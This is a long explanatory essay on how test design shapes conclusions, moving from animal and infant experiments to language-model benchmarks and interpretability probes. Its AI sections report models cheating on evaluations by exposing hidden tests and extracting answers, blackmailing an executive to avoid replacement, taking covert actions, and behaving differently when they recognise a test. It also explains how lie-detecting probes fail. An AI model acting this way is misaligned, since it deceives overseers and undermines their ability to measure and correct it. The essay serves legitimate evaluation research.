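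In *The Mentality of Apes*, Wolfgang Köhler (1925) objected to intelligence tests with hidden parts. He argued that the whole test should be visible to the animal, because an animal cannot apply its intelligence to parts it cannot see. Thorndike had thought one of his boxes unusual because he let the cat out whenever it licked or scratched itself, an act with no intelligible connection to a door. Köhler replied that the connection was far from apparent in the mechanical boxes too.

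Köhler tested chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1917. He blocked the direct way to fruit, left a roundabout way open, and let the animal survey the whole scene. In an early trial he hung a basket of fruit about two metres up. Its string ran through a ring in the roof to a loop over a tree branch three metres away. A chimpanzee named Sultan looked at the basket, thumped on the wall for a while, and then suddenly made for the tree. Sultan climbed to the loop and pulled the string while watching the basket, until a banana fell out.

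Köhler considered this result ambiguous. Sultan could have slipped the loop off the branch and let the basket drop, but he never tried. Köhler could not tell whether Sultan had failed to notice that the loop was loose or had not expected the basket to fall, and he moved on to simpler problems in which an animal's behavior could be interpreted in only one way.

A puzzle box shows whether an animal repeats what worked, and anyone with a watch can check the result. A cat that stopped to look around would have recorded a slower time. Köhler's set-up allowed an animal to pause and then act directly, but an observer had to judge whether this amounted to insight without knowing what the chimpanzee had learned earlier. Herbert Birch found in 1945 that most of his young chimpanzees failed to rake in food with a stick until they had spent a few days playing with sticks, so some of what looked like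 insight in Köhler's chimpanzees on Tenerife may have come from practice.

The two men also tested different species, so the contrast between their results can't be due to the paradigms alone. Köhler did test one dog, who ran round a fence in a smooth curve to reach food on the far side. When he dropped the food just beyond the wire, she stood pushing at the fence with her nose. She was only one dog, but her apparent intelligence depended on where he dropped the food.

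Observers influenced the animals in a famous later version of Thorndike's box, though he had claimed that his method prevented this. In the 1940s Edwin Guthrie and George Horton photographed cats that escaped by touching a pole. The cats rubbed against it in the same stereotyped way each time, and Guthrie and Horton took this as evidence of how habits form. But the cats were greeting the experimenters. In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard showed that cats rub against a pole in this way whenever they can see a person, whether or not they are rewarded.

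### The pigs that stopped banking coins

Thorndike's approach grew into *operant conditioning*, in which a trainer rewards an animal for a chosen response. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), Keller and Marian Breland described using the method outside the laboratory to train animals for shows, shop displays and television commercials. They had conditioned over 6,000 animals of 38 species. Most of the training worked well, but some of the failures had a pattern.

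The Brelands taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five coins for one helping of food. At first a pig would do this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months it began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air, until it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. Making the pig hungrier strengthened the habit. One raccoon learned to put a single coin in a box, though it was reluctant to let go. When the Brelands required two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, even though this earned no reward and delayed its food.

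The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. The animals drifted towards the way their species gets food. Pigs root, and raccoons rub and wash their prey. The Brelands blamed three unstated assumptions in conditioning theory: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that an animal can learn to attach any response to any stimulus about equally well.

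Why did laboratory psychologists miss this for so long? The apparatus is probably part of the answer. In the standard Skinner box a rat presses a lever and a device counts the presses. The lever is fixed to the wall, so the rat cannot carry it off or wash it, and anything else the rat does appears in the record only as a gap between presses. An experimenter who saw only those records would have no reason to doubt any of the three assumptions. (Psychologists have also turned their statistical tools into models of the mind, a more direct way for a method to supply a theory.)

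The Brelands chose their examples "more or less at random" from a larger number of failures and gave only a few rates. In one display, about 20% of the chickens dragged plastic capsules into the cage and pounded them instead of pecking them out to the customer. Still, the trouble appeared in pig after pig, and a pig rooting at a coin is easy to recognise without statistics. Their explanation is less secure than their observations. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) pointed out that the animals had begun to show behaviour closely tied to food before the food came, in response to objects that had once been neutral. This resembles Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal starts to treat a signal for food somewhat as it treats food. If so, the pigs were still learning, but not something the trainers had set out to teach or rewarded.

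### Searching for a toy and staring at a screen

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, by hiding toys from infants, including his own children. Infants younger than about eight months stopped reaching for a toy as soon as he covered it with a cloth. Between roughly eight and twelve months, they lifted the cloth, but if Piaget hid the toy several times in one place and then, in full view, in another, they searched in the first place. They began to find toys that he had moved while the toys were hidden only at around eighteen months. Piaget concluded that infants build up the idea of a permanent object over their first two years, largely through their own actions.

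In his tasks, an infant could show knowledge of a hidden object only by searching for it. To search, the infant also has to want the toy, plan to remove the cloth first, and control both hands well enough to do it. In the pass-rate notation, d might be close to zero in a five-month-old even if k is not.

Renée Baillargeon's 1987 study, *Object permanence in 3½- and 4½-month-old infants*, only required infants to look. They first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. An experimenter then placed a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the impossible event, the experimenter secretly moved the box out of the way, so the screen swung the full 180 degrees, apparently through the box.

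The impossible event used the full swing, which had already bored the infants, so if they cared only about new movements they should have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, the 4½-month-olds looked longer at the impossible one, as did the 3½-month-olds who had habituated quickly, but not those who had habituated slowly. Infants showed no such preference when Baillargeon ran the same screen movements without the box. She concluded that infants knew the box was still there, and that the screen could not pass through it, months before the age at which Piaget's infants searched for hidden objects.

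Critics replied that looking time measures interest, and that infants can find an event interesting without believing anything about a hidden box. Susan Rivera and colleagues argued in 1999 that infants simply prefer to watch a screen that moves further. In their experiment, 5½-month-olds who had not been habituated first looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was possible. Others argued that Baillargeon's infants had not fully lost interest in the familiar movement, and that infants who are only partly familiar with something often prefer it to something new.

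A general preference for larger movements should also have appeared in Baillargeon's control without the box, but it did not. Incomplete habituation would predict the effect among infants who habituated slowly rather than those who habituated quickly, although that comparison needs repeating. In the most direct reply, published in 2004, Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner dropped the habituation trials, so infants had no familiar event to prefer. Four-month-olds still looked longer when a wide object vanished completely behind a screen too narrow to hide it.

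Other ways of testing infants give mixed support to both sides. Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts reported in 1986 that five-month-olds reach in the dark to where they last saw an object, so they can act on something unseen when no cloth is in the way. But Yuko Munakata and colleagues found in 1997 that seven-month-olds who could retrieve a toy from behind a transparent screen often failed when the screen was opaque. Those infants could carry out the movements, so poor motor skill can't fully explain Piaget's results. Munakata suggested that an infant's memory of a hidden object strengthens gradually. A weak memory may make an infant look longer without being strong enough to guide a search. If she is right, there is no single age at which infants acquire object permanence, and the ages given in textbooks depend partly on the tasks used.

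### Abilities that appear overnight

Like a behavioural experiment, a benchmark for language models includes a prompt, a required answer format, and a scoring rule. The scoring rule alone can change how abilities appear to develop. In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and his co-authors collected tasks on which small language models scored near zero or no better than chance and much larger ones suddenly did well. They called such abilities *emergent* and pointed out that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

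Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules had created many of the jumps. Suppose a correct answer is ten *tokens* (words or pieces of words) long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten are right, so the model's expected score is p¹⁰.

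| Accuracy per token, p | Exact-match score, p¹⁰ | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When the accuracy per token, p, rises from 0.8 to 0.99, an increase of about a quarter, the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the gain in p. A small test exaggerates the jump further. A model with p = 0.5 has about a 91% chance of getting all of a hundred questions wrong, and a reader of the results would naturally conclude that it lacks the ability.

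"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring rule made improvement look sudden, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Rescoring the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to reach the right answer turned the sudden improvement into a gradual one. With far more test questions, small models turned out to score above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The paper also produced "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing equally harsh rules.

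Jason Wei replied that exact match, the harsh rule, is often the one people care about. If a sum comes to 38, an answer of 37 is wrong even though only one digit differs. This defends exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it leaves open whether anything changed suddenly inside the model. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offered evidence that sudden changes sometimes do occur. They plotted scores against how well models predicted text in training, instead of against model size. On several tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction had improved past a certain point, and for the multiple-choice tasks this remained true under continuous scoring rules.

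The p¹⁰ curve also assumes that token errors are independent, but in real models they tend to occur together. A model that fails to carry a digit, for example, may also get the next digit wrong. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, the exact-match score is p and the rule adds no jump. So the calculation shows that exact match can make steady progress look like a leap, but finding out whether it did in a given case requires rescoring the outputs. Anyone who reports a sudden ability should be able to show it under a scoring rule that gives partial credit.

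### Three ways to count a cheat

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, summarises a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks (METR, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would run on its final answer. In another case it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

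| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each row uses the same data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure puts Sol about level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and behind Claude Mythos. The last figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

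METR's standard rule is reasonable for a developer who wants to know how much honest work a model will deliver. It probably underestimates ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly. Counting cheating attempts as successes overestimates ability, because it credits Sol with software it never wrote. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. If models cheat more on tasks they find hard, discarding those attempts also leaves an easier sample of tasks, which is the same selection problem as with the electrode and the quiet neuron.

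METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the set-up can affect the horizon before anyone applies a scoring rule.

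### One model, two memories

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player must discover. A model needs a *harness* to play, which is the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored at most 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

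With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condensed long histories into summaries. OpenAI had already complained about such settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra also suggest that similar changes raise scores.

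The harness also changed what a researcher would conclude about how much extra reasoning helps. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7%, and the top setting did best, so effort seemed to matter a great deal. With the other harness, scores ranged only from 96.7 to 99.9%, and Astra did almost as well with effort set to "none" as at the maximum. The range was narrow partly because no score can exceed 100%.

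ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with. The other harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so taking that memory away from a model makes the comparison with people less fair. But if every developer supplied its own memory system, a difference between two scores might come from the memory system rather than the model.

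Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra a different one. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize calls it a step change but declines to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world.

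### When the model recognises the test

Cats do not know that they are in an experiment, but language models sometimes write in their reasoning that the situation looks like a test. Their training data includes a great deal about how people test language models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

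Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They asked the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of cases where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of cases where it stated that it was in a test. This is only a correlation, since a model already inclined towards blackmail might also be more inclined to write that the situation is real.

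In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to a task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the team found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over outside the tests. These experiments used models from 2025, and the scenarios were artificial enough that a careful reader might also have recognised them as tests.

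Behavioural tests usually assume that the subject would behave the same way if nobody were testing it. This assumption fails when a model can tell that it is being tested, so making scenarios more realistic helps only as long as models cannot distinguish them from real use. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It wrote that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to escape detection. It added that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

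## Probes: finding what the investigator has labelled

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which is one reason to examine its internal states as well as its behaviour. A probe is a standard tool for this. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a language model represents grammatical tense. She collects a few thousand sentences and labels each one 1 if it is in the past tense and 0 if it is not. She runs them through the model and saves the activation h that it computes for each sentence at one layer. Then she fits a small classifier to the pairs of activations and labels, typically

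p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for past-tense sentences and close to 0 for the rest. The language model itself stays as it was. Finally, she tries the classifier on sentences she had set aside. If half of them are in the past tense and the classifier gets 95% right, the activations contain information about tense.

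She has made two choices that more data will not correct. The first is the label, which means the probe can test only for tense. If the model instead sorts sentences by whether an event is finished, which often coincides with the past tense, the probe will still score fairly well on tense. The second is the form of the answer. The sum w·h + b can divide the activations only with a flat boundary, so this *linear* probe has the linear representation hypothesis built into it. A *nonlinear* probe, with an extra layer between input and output, can draw curved boundaries. In the best-known case, researchers mistook a problem with the label for evidence about the form of the model's representation.

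### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The lists contained only the names of squares, such as E3, with no board or rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. A second network, trained without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the possible four, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

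Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represented the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong. Always answering "empty" would get 47% wrong, but a linear probe on an untrained copy of the network got only 26.7% wrong, so training seemed to have added little. The best nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong, against 25.4% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, and that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This made Othello-GPT look like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

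*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but changed the labels. A disc was labelled "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so a disc that stays black changes its label every turn.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
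| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The 75.0% is a few points below what Li and colleagues found for the same kind of probe, but the gap between the rows is far larger. With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the nonlinear probe had done with the old ones. The new labels make sense in hindsight, because Othello has the same rules for both colours. A network that predicts legal moves has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, and colour matters only for telling them apart.

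### The arithmetic of the wrong label

A toy example with two numbers shows why the linear probe failed to recover a disc's colour. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. If the activation contains only m and t, the disc's colour is the product m·t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white.

| m | t | m·t | Colour |
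|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | white |

A linear probe for colour computes w₁m + w₂t + b, which must be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. Adding the first two rows cancels the weights and leaves 2b, so b must be positive. Adding the last two rows also leaves 2b, so b must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, and the best possible probe gets three of the four rows right, or 75%. (The real probe's score of 75% matches this only by coincidence, because it also had to classify empty squares.) A probe for m is always right with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = b = 0.

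A nonlinear probe can get colour right with two hidden units. One computes m + t and the other −m − t, each replaces negative results with zero, and their outputs add up to 2 for black and 0 for white. The probe has then done the multiplication itself, and we can't tell from its score that the network never did. The accuracy of the nonlinear probe was good evidence that the activations contained the position, but it didn't show much about how.

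If the network had stored colour and turn instead, "mine" would have been their product, and the linear probe for it would have failed. The 99.6% result is therefore a real finding about the network. But a probe can only test labels that somebody has already guessed. In the toy, the investigator can get a hint by fitting one colour probe to black's turns and another to white's. Both are perfect, but their weights are opposite, and she would probably ask why.

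Changing the activations, a common check on probes, did not decide between the two descriptions. Both teams edited the network's internal board and counted wrong predictions about which moves were legal on the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the nonlinear colour probe and 0.10 with the "mine" and "yours" directions, against about 2.7 with no edit. Stronger evidence for the new labels comes from components of the network that Nanda and colleagues found without using a probe. These components draw information only from every other move, that is, from one player's moves.

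Nanda and colleagues described the original labels as a case of "projecting our preconceptions", and they doubted that there is always a fact about which labels are natural. For example, a neuron in a model of physics might store the squared distance between two objects, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. An investigator could describe that neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Their description of Othello-GPT is also incomplete. Late in a game, the network often settles on legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recover the whole board, so it may use a shortcut that nobody has labelled. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven different language models trained on Othello all learned the board layout, so this representation does not seem to be peculiar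 to one network.

### When the probe does the work

The nonlinear probe in the toy did a single multiplication. A larger one, given enough examples, can learn almost any labelling as long as the activations still identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe contributes. They used probes that predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it fixed, so that "the" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its category. Hewitt and Liang called this a *control task* and defined

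selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe learned meaningless labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it also often labelled the word ending in -s as a plural proper noun, apparently because it had combined a clue for "plural" with a clue for "name". The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

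Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Like earlier studies, Hewitt and Liang found that part of speech was slightly easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second, with 97.2% accuracy against 96.6%. But selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They attribute this to the first layer making it easier to tell which word it is, which is a strong clue to the word's part of speech. Even a version of ELMo with random weights in the layers that combine words into sentences gave 96.3% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as an earlier paper had done.

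*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) reasonably objects that a control task always gives a word the same label, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates a probe not by its accuracy but by the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure directly penalises complicated probes.

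A larger problem is that random labels expose only memorising. A probe can be highly selective while following some other real property that accompanies the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property in question. A better control targets the other property that the probe is suspected of following. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result.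 They scored both kinds of probe by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

### Present but unused

A probe may be accurate, simple and well controlled and still report something that the network ignores. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by deleting the information. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations and removed the direction it had found,

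h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w,

then trained a new probe on what was left, removed that direction too, and continued until no linear probe could beat a constant guess. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. It got 94% right before any removal, a high figure because the word was visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
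|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Judging by probe accuracy, the top two properties in the table look equally well represented, but BERT's word prediction depends heavily on one and not at all on the other, phrase boundaries, at least from the last layer onwards. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the table hardly supports this. Erasing them meant removing 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries, which destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, though six is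 a small sample.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks trained on a task that required a property such as tense with networks trained on a task that did not, and probes recovered the property about as well from both. The method in *Amnesic Probing* can miss information that a network uses, because it deletes only what a linear probe can find. In the Othello toy, it would find no linear trace of colour to delete, although a later layer could still compute colour from m and t.

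### Truth and its companions

Many recent probes are meant to detect lies. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models separate true statements from false ones along a direction, and that a probe trained on one subject works on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the wording of the statements could explain this. A classifier given only short sequences of words was trained on statements about cities and scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes had scored 96% and 99% on two sizes of model, so they were detecting something beyond the wording.

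A probe trained to detect truth can detect something else instead. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple affirmative statements is nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it gets negated statements almost exactly backwards. One explanation uses the same arithmetic as the Othello example. Let a be +1 if the two things in a statement belong together, as Paris and France do, and −1 otherwise. Let p be −1 if the statement contains "not" and +1 otherwise. Truth is the product a·p. In affirmative statements p is always +1, so a and truth are the same, and training on these statements alone can't teach a probe to distinguish them. If the early layers contain a but not yet the product, the probe will detect a. The problem disappears in the middle layers, presumably because the network has combined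 a and p by then.

Probes for deception face the same difficulty, and more properties tend to accompany deception. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that in 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and on role-play, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that the probes were not yet robust.

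von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put these and other published probes through harder tests. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came with a character's instructions and every true one did not, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. The team then placed both answers under the character's instructions. In a further test, the right answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. Told to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]".

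| What separates the two classes in the probe's training data | AUROC, both answers under the character's instructions | AUROC, formatting test |
|---|---|---|
| True or false statements | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same true statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive answers | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the information in the prompt | 0.901 | 0.032 |
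| True or false statements, including some where the instructions demand the false one | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the first four probes nearly always score the obedient wrong answer as the honest one because of the data they were trained on. In the first row, a user asks the model to state a fact, so a true statement is also an obedient one. In the second row, all the statements are true, but only some fit the instruction.

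Suppose a probe's score is uT + vC, where T is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and C is +1 for an obedient answer and −1 for a disobedient one. If T and C always agree in training, the score is (u + v)T, and any weights with a positive sum fit the training data perfectly. When T and C disagree, the score becomes (u − v)T, which ranks false answers above true ones whenever v is larger than u. The usual fitting methods give more weight to the stronger signal, so a probe may well follow obedience if obedience takes up more of the activation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports an example in which truth probes fitted only to contexts where the model complied scored near zero on deceptive ones, while probes fitted to a mixture scored 1.000 at the final layer.

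The last row of the table is the team's own probe. They designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the formatting test is expected. The 0.976 is better evidence because that data did not include the characters. von Klinski and colleagues expect other companions remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for known companions almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers were given under a character's instructions.

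The labels also determine what counts as a lie, and researchers disagree about this. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is only playing a part. In one set of examples in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and *true* statements are counted as lies because they defy what the user expects. Even a probe that worked well under one of these definitions would be wrong by the other.

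Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. The probes were close to guessing, at about 0.55, on the pretend-dishonest set and on answers that a model had changed to please the user. But a single probe trained on all the data did well on every kind. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no common direction, since the training data may not have singled it out. Still, a direction that satisfies both definitions of lying cannot be tracking literal truth alone.

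The common direction may also have little effect on the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along it in a smaller model, the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one fell by about 7%, whereas most directions specific to one kind of truth raised them, by about 5% on average. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours the specific directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

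Even a probe that transfers successfully may be measuring something other than what its label names. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a lie probe between geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each, but notes that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a truth probe that researchers fitted to a model's first answers and left unchanged while the user replied. The probe's reading followed whichever answer the model kept, so it may have measured the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's truth.

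Probes take little compute and leave the model unchanged, so they can still be useful where someone has checked them on similar material. In one careful use, *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained on four rival descriptions of the world, using a single truth probe fitted once to the original model. The researchers also ran the probe on negated versions of the same claims, for which a probe that tracks truth should give the opposite results.

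Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms when used as a lie detector, because lies are rare in ordinary use. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, and one answer in a thousand is a lie. Out of a million answers, it would flag 950 lies and 49,950 honest answers, so fewer than 2% of the flagged answers would be lies. The probe could still be useful if someone can check the flagged answers in another way, since they make up only about 5% of all answers but include 95% of the lies.

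## Sparse autoencoders: what they assume about the shape of concepts

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train one to rebuild a network's activations from a few parts at a time, then examine the parts to find out which concepts the network represents. This lets them find concepts they hadn't labeled, though the SAE's design still limits what they can find.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

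An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a list z, which usually has many more entries than h. Each entry is the value of one latent. The decoder uses z to build an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = σ(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here σ is a simple non-linear function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each latent has its own column in W_d, which is a direction in activation space, so ĥ is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. An SAE therefore has the linear representation hypothesis built in.

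Training adjusts W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d over millions of activations to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is a sparsity penalty, S(z), weighted by λ. S(z) is usually either the sum of the latent values or the number of nonzero latents. Without a limit like this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every activation, too many for anyone to interpret.

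In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model whose activations have 768 entries. The number of latents in each SAE, called its *width*, ranged from 768 to 98,304, but on average only 35 to 44 were active at once. Researchers usually name a latent by reading texts that activate it, so the problems with interpreting a neuron from the sentences that activate it most apply here too.

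### What each encoder takes for granted

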